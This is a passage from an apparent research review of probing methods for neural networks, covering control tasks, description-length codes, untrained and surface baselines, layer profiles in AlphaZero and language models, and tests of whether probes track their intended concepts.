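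Their own method trains a sequence of 200 vectors, placed before the sentence, to steer the model into producing the tag itself. On trained GPT-2, its selectivity was 19.8, the lowest of the three methods. On the random copy, it tagged 13.1 per cent of words correctly, barely more than the 12.6 per cent from always choosing the most common tag, while the nonlinear probe reached 47.9 per cent. The selectivity result suggests that the method is the most prone of the three to learning the task by itself, but the random-copy result suggests that it is the least prone. A trained network makes words easy to identify, which helps any method that has to memorise a tag for each word. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or networks.

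Control tasks also need recurring items, such as words, to which they can assign random labels. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to build them for properties of whole sentences, which seldom repeat. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to positions in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether activations copied from a given position let the model solve a task. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives each position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position, so a probe can learn only each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

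Some researchers argue that certain tasks need no control. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a probe predicts how often a letter occurs in words outside its training set, so it cannot have memorised the count for each word, but it could still have learned the letter counts of recurring word parts.

Unseen words can also distort selectivity. For some numerical properties of word sequences, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports a selectivity higher than the real probe's score. This can happen only if the control score is negative, which it was because the control probe could not predict labels for words that were not in its training data. Reporting both scores along with their difference makes such cases visible.

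### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the search for selective probes altogether. A probe's average loss on new examples, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, equals

H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p. Because it is never negative, H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe raises this bound, so the strongest probe available gives the best estimate. On this view, there is no distinction between the probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

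Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. A lookup table would solve such a task perfectly, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise poorly, they argue, although memory is also part of how people know a language. Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe often mistakenly labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe had combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, which the network may not do. Pimentel and colleagues answer that stronger probes make fewer mistakes overall and so give a less misleading picture of the network.

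Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction. They rewrite the loss as

H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

and argue that it can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe has learned the task well. The equation supports something in both positions. Since the last term cannot be negative, a loss well below H(T) on new examples always means that the information is present. But if two layers give different losses, the equation does not show whether they differ in information or in how closely the probe fits.

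Control tasks agree only weakly on which probes are good with the alternative proposed by Pimentel and colleagues, which compares the activations with a version that keeps only word identity. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would be full agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless say that the criteria "highly agree", and they call these values comparable to two other correlations, but those are equally weak. Belinkov's review repeats that the two criteria are almost equivalent.

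Pimentel and colleagues, who argue for using the strongest probe, acknowledge that a perfect probe would get the same score from every layer that preserves the sentence, so it would reveal facts about language but none about the network. They conclude that researchers should instead study how easy the information is to extract, but leave open how to measure that. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information was never the purpose of probing. The strongest probe is therefore the right tool for testing whether information is present at all, for example when checking that a data set has been anonymised, but comparing layers requires some measure of how easy the information is to extract.

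### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort by the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the message also needs bits to convey it.

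The online code does this indirectly. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

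Suppose Alice sends 80 yes-or-no labels for each of two concepts. For simplicity, each probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

| Block | Probe trained on | First concept: probability | Bits | Second concept: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nothing | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 10 labels | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 20 labels | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
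| 41–80 | 40 labels | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 12.9 |
| Total | | | 19.2 | | 47.6 |

Even if both probes are equally accurate after training on all 80 labels, the message for the second concept is about two and a half times as long, because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

The second method, the variational code, counts the probe's weights explicitly. Its length is

KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p(label | activations) ]

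Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to encode, and training removes units that take more bits than they save.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the part-of-speech task on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the bottom layer of word vectors, accuracy was higher for the control tags (96.3 per cent) than for the real ones (93.7), so selectivity was negative. The online code was still longer for the control tags, at 302 kilobits against 173 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer, it took 515 kilobits for the control tags and 96 for the real ones, compared with about 5,100 for sending the labels without a probe. The variational code cut the probe's hidden layers there to 55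 and 35 units for the real tags, but kept 272 and 260 for the control tags. Across ten probe settings on the word vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, and description length never did. Description length also ranks ELMo's first contextual layer ahead of the second, at 96 kilobits against 115, which agrees with the later result from Hewitt and colleagues.

With this method, a researcher still has to choose the kind of probe and either the block sizes or the distribution α, and the kind of probe may affect which concepts are easy to learn. Lengths also grow with the number of labels, so they can be compared only between layers or tasks with the same number of examples and possible labels.

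### Input, untrained-network and surface baselines

Other checks replace the activations and keep the real labels, so they work for any concept. The simplest runs the probe on the input. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText, a set of word vectors that does not. For parts of speech, their strongest probes extracted more information from BERT than from fastText in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they extracted more from BERT in every language, but the gain was at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty. In some languages the measured gain was negative. The true gain cannot be negative, by the data processing inequality, but the probes had too little data to extract everything that BERT contains.

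Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's accuracy can come from the architecture alone. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) found that probes on the best trained networks beat probes on untrained ones by only a few percentage points when they used all the available training labels. The gap was much larger with fewer labels. Random layers mix the words of a sentence together but preserve information about them, and probes recovered neighbouring words better from the untrained networks than from any trained one. Measuring description length also makes the difference between trained and untrained networks clearer. For parts of speech at ELMo's first contextual layer, Voita and Titov found accuracies of 97.8 per cent with trained weights and 95.7 per cent with random ones, but the random weights required a message 50 per cent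 longer.

The meaning of "untrained" varies between studies. The random network in the ELMo comparison kept the trained word vectors, and a linear probe still tagged 96.3 per cent of words correctly. The random copy of GPT-2 kept none of the trained weights, and the best probe on it reached 47.9 per cent. The data and training also differed, but a baseline that keeps the word vectors is much harder to beat. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) makes such choices explicit by copying one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer. It measures how much of each layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output in image networks. Copying how often each unit is active, for instance, tended to make the input harder to reconstruct. A single comparison between trained and random weights combines the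 effects of all these properties.

A third baseline is the best classifier researchers can build from surface features of the input, such as which words or letter sequences occur. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict what kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the property predicted. They also beat classifiers that used short word sequences or a separate model's sentence vectors.

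*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three baselines, each to rule out a different explanation for a probe's score. The first shuffles the training labels across all examples, which leaves the probe nothing to generalise, so a test score above chance would indicate a fault in the procedure. This baseline does not measure how well the probe can memorise words. The second is a classifier based on letter sequences, which measures how well the text alone predicts the labels. The third replaces the activations with 64 random weighted sums of them to test whether the probe needs the full vector. These sums still carry information from the network, so the score they produce is not a chance level.

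### Requiring a probe to beat a surface classifier

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, turned the surface baseline into a formal test of whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe learns to separate the suspect questions from similar ones that the model has probably not seen. Since any difference in style or topic would also separate them, Braun trains a second classifier on word vectors, letter sequences, text statistics and the probabilities that an unrelated language model gives to the text. Excess separability at a layer is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy. On WikiMIA, a widely used data set in which the seen and unseen texts come from different periods, the surface classifier alone reached about 86 per cent, so Braun drew no conclusion from that data set.

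The subtraction was unreliable even in simulations where the model had seen nothing. As the number of surface features grew from 96 to 1,200, the baseline surface classifier became harder to fit and its accuracy fell from 65 to 57 per cent. This made the probe seem better by comparison, and the test's false positive rate rose from 3 to 99 per cent.

Braun's solution was to test how the probe's accuracy changes across layers, using weights that add up to zero. The surface classifier has the same accuracy whichever layer the probe reads, so it cancels out:

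Σ wₗ (probeₗ − surface) = Σ wₗ probeₗ

This still assumes that surface differences are equally easy to read at every layer. To check, Braun split questions the model had not seen into two groups by a surface feature and measured how well a probe could tell the groups apart at each layer. Accuracy varied by up to 29 percentage points across the layers of the Pythia language models, so the test also has to subtract this layer-by-layer accuracy.

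The profile is a noisy estimate. Braun applied the test to models whose developers had inserted benchmark questions into the training data 7 or 50 times. One of four comparisons appeared significant, with a p-value of 0.0075. When Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the subtracted profile, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and the test detected no contamination even in the model trained on the questions 50 times.

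## Comparing early and late layers

Braun's test depends on how a probe's accuracy changes from one layer to the next. A graph of accuracy at every layer, called a layer profile, shows where in a network a concept becomes readable and whether it stays readable. Without a profile, researchers can easily miss a concept. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that a poor choice of layer can make information look absent from a language model that does contain it.

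### Making a layer profile

A profile compares layers fairly only if everything except the layer stays the same: the inputs, labels, type of probe, split between training and test examples, and method of choosing the penalty. Each point on the graph is a score on held-out examples, and the first point should be the raw-input baseline.

Layers often differ in size, and a probe with more activations has an advantage. Alain and Bengio faced this problem in Inception v3, an image network, and kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations per layer. They admit that this favours small layers, since 1,000 is a quarter of a layer with 4,000 activations but only 0.2 per cent of one with 426,320. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, instead average each unit's activations over the whole picture, which gives layers of different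 shapes a common format.

Layers also differ in the scale of their activations. If one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's, its probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, so the same penalty on weight size constrains it less. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no higher than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation before fitting the probe removes most of this difference.

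Neighbouring layers often score so similarly that chance determines which one scores highest. The method in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* therefore aims to select any layer on the plateau of highest scores.

### The network's own classes

Alain and Bengio made profiles for the classes that networks were trained to recognise, including those of ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 16 blocks of layers. They averaged each unit's output over the picture and fitted a linear probe after every block. A probe on the raw input was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The table shows the probes' error at the start and end of each group of blocks with the same number of units.

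| Blocks | Activations per probe | Error after first block | Error after last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error rose only once, by one percentage point between blocks 7 and 8. Some of the improvement may come from the probe's growing size. The largest single drop, of ten points, occurred between blocks 13 and 14, where the number of activations doubled. But the error also fell within every group, where the probe's size stayed the same. Inception v3 showed the same steady improvement.

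The last step of a classification network is a linear classifier, so training pushes the final layer to make the classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio describe any separability in earlier layers as a by-product. Training does not push the network to separate other concepts. For example, a network that tells zebras from horses by their manes does not need to make stripes easier to read at each layer, and later layers may discard information about stripes.

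Probe accuracy can rise with depth even in an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits with random weights, the probe's error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers, mostly at the first ReLU.

Profiles can also reveal faults that don't show up in the network's own accuracy. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past its first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the skipped half.

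### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues made profiles for concepts that AlphaZero's network had never been trained to predict. Its training consisted of a million steps of self-play and used no human games or labels. The network's policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and its value output estimates the result of the game. During play, a search procedure uses both outputs to examine possible continuations, but the study covers only the network.

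The study took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates positions with hand-written formulas for things like material (the value of the pieces), mobility and king safety. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They took positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates, and used the same positions for every stage of the network's training. Positions from AlphaZero's own games would have changed as it improved, which could have changed the scores.

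For each graded concept and each of the 20 layers, they chose the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ| + λ|b|

where zₙ is the vector of 16,384 activations for position n, cₙ is the value of the concept and N is the number of training positions. The L1 penalty leaves most weights at zero. McGrath and colleagues chose λ from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 using validation positions, separately for each probe. Yes-or-no concepts used a logistic version of the same probe.

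They scored graded concepts on the test positions with the coefficient of determination,

r² = 1 − Σ (cₘ − gₘ)² / Σ (cₘ − c̄)²

where gₘ is the probe's prediction for test position m and c̄ is the average value of the concept. Suppose four positions have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Always predicting the average, 1.5, would give 5, so r² is 0.9. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions no better than the average give 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing again gives 0.

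McGrath and colleagues repeated all this for versions of the network saved during training. They call the resulting grid of scores for each concept, by layer and training step, a "what-when-where plot". Its two baselines are the raw input at layer zero and the untrained network at step zero. As a third baseline, they trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

### Where and when the concepts appear

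Different concepts had very different profiles in the trained network:

| Concept | Profile |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance | peak early, then fall |
| Value of one player's pieces | high everywhere, including the input |
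| Difference between the two players' piece values | rises with depth |
| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | low everywhere |

The most common pattern was a rapid rise followed by a plateau, typically after layer 10. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers select a move or compute things outside the researchers' list of concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, researchers explored the second possibility by looking for concepts that people lack and teaching them to grandmasters.

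The gradual rise in the early layers comes partly from the network's architecture. At each computation step, the activations for a square depend only on that square and its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop at the far end of a diagonal takes several steps to arrive. In the first layer, McGrath and colleagues found a pattern for diagonal moves that reached at most three squares. A probe for queen captures can therefore detect short-range captures in earlier layers than long-range ones. The layer at which a concept becomes detectable may reflect how far information has to travel across the board rather than how abstract the concept is.

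Recognizing a checkmate threat requires working out what the opponent could do next, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search procedure.

Many of the profiles began to rise at around 32,000 training steps. Probes for Stockfish's total score did poorly until about 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 by 64,000 and levelled off at 128,000. The network's play improved over the same period, and the version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied these games before he saw the probe results. He judged that the earlier version had only a crude understanding of material and that the later one understood it well. A second training run produced similar profiles.

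### Why a score can fall

Scores for threats, imbalance and Stockfish's version of material peaked early and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information in a further calculation and then discard it, or may keep it in a nonlinear form that their probe cannot detect. Either way, a researcher who examined only the last layer would miss these concepts.

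McGrath and colleagues used only sparse linear probes, which allows a third explanation that they raise for threats. The late layer may still encode the information linearly, but over so many activations that the L1 penalty prevents the probe from using them all. Their profiles can't distinguish between the three explanations. Fitting a linear probe with a weaker penalty and a nonlinear probe to the same late layer would help to do so.

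The trend across layers also depends on how the concept is defined. Stockfish's material score, which includes adjustments for the position, became harder to read from later layers. A simpler measure counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and the difference between the two players' totals became easier to read. The decline for Stockfish's score therefore does not mean that later layers lose information about who has more material.

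The simpler measure also exposes a weakness in the input baseline. Each player's total is a weighted sum of the raw inputs, so the difference between the totals is too, and an unrestricted linear probe could have read it from the input. The sparse probe could not, because its sparsity penalty limited it to a small part of the input. A low score at layer zero may therefore result from the penalty, and some of the later rise may show that the network packs the information into fewer activations.

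### The probe's largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the 0.05 per cent of test positions, about 15, where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off at layer 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of these, the probe's score for White was higher than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

They think the two programs' search procedures explain this. When pieces are being exchanged, Stockfish searches further before it evaluates the position, so its formula doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the coming capture into account. If so, the probe's errors come from a real difference between AlphaZero's evaluation and Stockfish's. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they examined, and they did not adjust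 the cut-off to get the result. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and they expect that many errors in other cases are failures of the probe.

### Predicting the network's evaluation from the concepts

A probe predicts a concept from the activations. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value output v from a list of concepts c:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the range of the value output. When the concepts were the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights approached the pieces' traditional chess values after 128,000 training steps.

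McGrath and colleagues then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, scaled to the same spread so that their weights were comparable. In the 2022 journal version, which covers three training runs, they found detectable weights for material and space after 2,000 steps. Weights for king safety, threats and mobility were detectable after 8,000 steps but grew substantially only from 32,000. The weight for imbalance stayed close to zero. In the 2021 version, material starts to count only at 16,000 steps.

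Probes detect both threats and imbalance less accurately in later layers, yet threats help to predict the network's evaluation and imbalance hardly does. A drop in probe accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a concept matters to the output. The regression doesn't show this either, because a concept can predict the output without the network using it. Deleting a concept may also do the most damage in a different layer from the one where probes detect it best.

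### Limits of the chess study

Sparse probes do poorly on concepts that depend on location. Suppose the network has a unit for each square that activates when a queen on that square can be captured. Queens are at risk much more often on some squares than on others, so the probe may keep weights only for the high-risk squares and miss threatened queens elsewhere. Its r² would then be below 1 even though the network has complete information about the concept.

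A concept such as threats combines facts with judgement. If the probe scores badly, the network may not compute threats, or it may compute them but weigh them differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues add that there is no r² value above which a concept counts as present. They find a sharp rise from one layer to the next more convincing than a high score alone.

They also acknowledge that testing on held-out positions cannot rule out correlated features. Changing one concept while keeping the others fixed would be a better test, but this is often impossible in chess. If a rook attacks a queen that is shielding its own king, moving the queen to safety would put the king in check.

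### Later chess networks

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a newer chess network with 18 layers and 270 million weights, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. Probe accuracy was about 80 to 85 per cent at layers 2 and 5 but only 50 to 65 per cent at layer 15. They conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do and the later ones drift towards "alien representations".

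The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The study probed only four layers, took its ordinary chess positions from a suite of 1,500, and reported no control with random labels. It also gave no score for the raw input, so the high accuracy in early layers may owe little to the network's computation. The linear probes read only the last of 79 tokens, the one the network uses to assess a move, so later layers may store the concepts at other tokens. A small nonlinear probe read all the tokens, but its accuracy was only 57 to 67 per cent even on ordinary chess. As with AlphaZero, the information may also have changed form, which would not in itself make it alien.

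*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows Stockfish's concepts through a 15-layer chess network. At each layer, it derives the moves the network would favour if its calculation stopped there, instead of training a probe. Preferences for most concepts fluctuated up to layer 5 and were stable from layer 6 to layer 10.

A profile may also change with the conditions under which the network runs. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a player's rating as an input. Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured how much this changed the network's score for a given move. Averaging the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes, shows how deep in the network the relevant calculation takes place.

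As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, this average moved deeper by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once and by 0.2 to 0.3 layers for blunders, although the network's weights did not change. Blunders become less likely as the rating rises, so greater confidence in the move cannot explain their shift. Litman measured where the calculation affects the move, not where a probe can read a concept. Even so, the result is a reason to remake a profile when the network's instructions or settings change.

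### Language models

Li and Subramani probed every layer of 25 language models for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked". In English, linear probes identified inflection with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy at almost every layer. Accuracy for the dictionary form started at 80 to 100 per cent and fell with depth. The largest drop was in Turkish, from 95 to 25 per cent.

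Li and Subramani write in their introduction that the dictionary form becomes "increasingly non-linear" in later layers. Their comparison of probes gives this claim little support, because a probe with 64 hidden units was only slightly more accurate than the linear one, and less selective. For both probes, selectivity for the dictionary form was close to zero at every depth. This is also weak evidence, because the real task and the control task both mainly require the probe to match each word to a memorised label. Li and Subramani also point out that there are far more dictionary forms than inflections, which makes the dictionary form harder to predict.

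In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that information can become hard to read without disappearing. They trained linear probes to identify the token at each position in several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy started high in the early layers, dropped to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. They suggest that the middle layers temporarily encode the token differently.

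The structure of these two model families supports that reading, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Any information about a token that reappears in a later layer must have passed through the middle layers at the same position, unless the model can guess the token from the preceding text. The recovery therefore means that the middle layers may lose some of this information, but not all of it.

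How well layers capture the meaning of a sentence can also rise and fall with depth. Rizwan and colleagues found that performance on tasks such as classifying or retrieving texts improved up to the middle layers, dipped, and then recovered. The best layer was usually among the last few, but not always the very last.

The truth of a statement seems to be easiest to read from layers earlier than that. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, in which a linear classifier applied to preprocessed activations from layer 12 told true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. In later layers, the information was either lost or no longer linearly separable, so the two explanations from the AlphaZero study also apply.

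*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that, on a task about sequences, a nonlinear probe reached 91 per cent accuracy at layer 5, whereas a linear measure reached 60 per cent only at layer 20. However, the linear measure seems to apply the model's own output step to each layer's activations, without training a separate probe. If so, the two methods differ in training as well as linearity, and a trained linear probe might have succeeded well before layer 20.

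### Tracing how a probe's score builds up

A profile shows where a score rises but not which earlier calculations cause the rise. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, investigated this in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used circuit tracing, which follows a result back through the network to the parts that produced it. Researchers usually trace the model's choice of next token, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies related tools to Leela Chess Zero, a successor to AlphaZero. Palit and colleagues traced the score of a probe instead:

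1. They trained linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at every layer.
2. They replaced the model's main nonlinear components with transcoders, which are networks that approximate each component's output using a few active features from a large dictionary.
3. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the probe's score, directly or through later features.
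4. They drew the result as a graph, with features as points and contributions as connections.

In Gemma-2-2B, the average score for toxic passages rose most steeply at layer 22. However, the graphs led back to features in the first layer that already predicted much of the final score. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence, and another to slurs and strong expletives. A network may therefore first pick up a concept before the layer where the score rises most steeply. The curves also show raw scores rather than accuracy, and raw scores can rise simply because activations get larger.

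Palit and colleagues then tested whether the shape of a graph predicts the probe's accuracy. They described each graph with 35 statistics, such as how much a few features dominate the contributions. More accurate probes tended to have graphs with a few strongly contributing features. A model that used all 35 statistics ranked the probes by accuracy almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer.

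This test may overstate how well the method would work on a new concept. Palit and colleagues held out individual pairs of concept and layer, so the model could learn from the same concept in neighbouring layers. From the middle of the network onwards, graphs for neighbouring layers overlap by about 90 per cent. Holding out a whole concept would be a harder test. Palit and colleagues also suggest that the graphs could indicate, without any probe, how well a layer encodes a concept, but each graph starts from the direction of a trained probe, and training the probe requires labels.

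To check that the traced features produce the score, they removed the features that appeared in the probe's graph but not in the graph for the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, the toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the model's next token never changed. Removing the features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but lowered the toxicity score by 0.7. Some separation is expected, because they chose each set of features for its effect on one result and left out features that appeared in both graphs.

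The results for truthfulness were weaker. Removing the probe's own features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in a quarter of cases. The same removal left the score almost unchanged in Llama-3.2-1B. The method also depends on the transcoders, since a graph cannot show a feature that they miss or merge with another.

The truthfulness probe also relied on features less general than truthfulness. One of the most informative responds to the names of cities and countries. The data included false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin", so a probe could do well by detecting mismatched places.

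## Checking that the probe follows the intended concept

To measure concept alignment, researchers need examples in which the intended concept occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or in which those features occur without it. If a truthfulness probe relies on place names, testing it on held-out statements of the same kind would not reveal this, and neither would a random-label control.

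### Probes trained only on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a probe can become without seeing its concept at all. They read activations from the first of the last three blocks of ResNet-50, the image network in which Alain and Bengio had measured error by layer. Their concepts were 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, from the Broden collection, which also marks the outline of each object. For a concept such as "horse", the procedure was:

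1. Train an ordinary linear probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run this probe on more pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly flags.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives, now labelled "horse", from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 pictures with horses and 100 without, using the correct labels.

The ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent, and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the probes trained on false positives achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probes' gain over chance, even though they were trained without any examples of the concept.

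The two probes for a concept also had similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62, which corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees. Ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from correlated features. The cosine similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the false positives are images that score unusually high on the first probe. A probe that separates them from typical negatives will therefore tend to point in a similar direction, whatever the first probe has learned. Some false positives may also share real parts with the concept, as a cow shares legs and a tail with a horse. But the accuracy result doesn't depend on the probes'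 directions. If a probe trained without any images of horses can score 74 per cent, a score of 81 per cent is weak evidence that a probe detects horses.

Visualizing what the probes respond to gives more direct evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues started from random images and adjusted them until the activations matched a probe's direction. The images for "car" contained patches of road and vegetation, and those for "boat" contained water. Maps of each region's contribution to the score showed that many probes for "building" relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

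### Three measures of alignment

The first measure, hard accuracy, uses the outlines to cut each object out of its test picture and place it on a random background that doesn't contain the concept. If x̃ᵢ is the altered version of test picture i, yᵢ its label, ŷ the probe's answer and M the number of pictures, then

hard accuracy = (1/M) Σ 1[ ŷ(x̃ᵢ) = yᵢ ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A probe that detects horses should still recognise one on a beach, but a probe that detects pasture should not.

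The second measure, the segmentation score, tests whether the evidence for the concept comes from the object itself. The layer computes a grid of activations, so a linear probe's score splits exactly into one contribution per position:

φₚ = b/P + Σ_c v_cp z_cp

Here P is the number of positions, and the sum runs over the units c at position p, with activations z and weights v. The constant b is shared equally among the positions. Setting negative contributions to zero gives φ⁺. With m equal to 1 inside the object's outline and 0 outside it, the score over N pictures is

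S = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σₚ mᵢₚ φ⁺ᵢₚ / Σₚ φ⁺ᵢₚ ]

Suppose a picture has four regions with contributions of 3, 1, −2 and 4, and the object covers the first two. The positive contributions add up to 8, of which 4 lie on the object, so the score is 0.5. If a probe spread its positive evidence evenly over the picture, its score would equal the fraction of the picture that the object covers, so a low score is weaker evidence against the probe when the object is small.

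The third measure is robustness to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If Δzᵢ is the resulting change in the activations and v is the concept direction, scaled to length one, then

R = 1 − (1/N) Σ |v·Δzᵢ| / ‖Δzᵢ‖

where ‖Δzᵢ‖ is the length of the change. R is 1 if the changes are all perpendicular to the concept direction and 0 if they all lie along it.

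Values of R close to 1 are easy to get. At the usual picture size, this layer has 2,048 units at each of 49 positions, or 100,352 activations. With that many dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is nearly perpendicular to any given change in activations and would score about 0.997. Ordinary probes scored 0.989 for flipped pictures but only 0.938 for new backgrounds. A score of 0.938 means that a change of background moves activations about 25 times as much along the concept direction as along a random one.

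### Accuracy against alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared several ways of fitting a probe. One uses the outlines during training: the probe has to predict, from the contribution of each position, whether the object covers that position. Another, called pooling, adds up each unit's activations over the grid first, so that the probe has a single weight per unit for all 49 positions. These are the averages for probes trained on 50 positive and 50 negative pictures:

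| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Average of the two pooled probes | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

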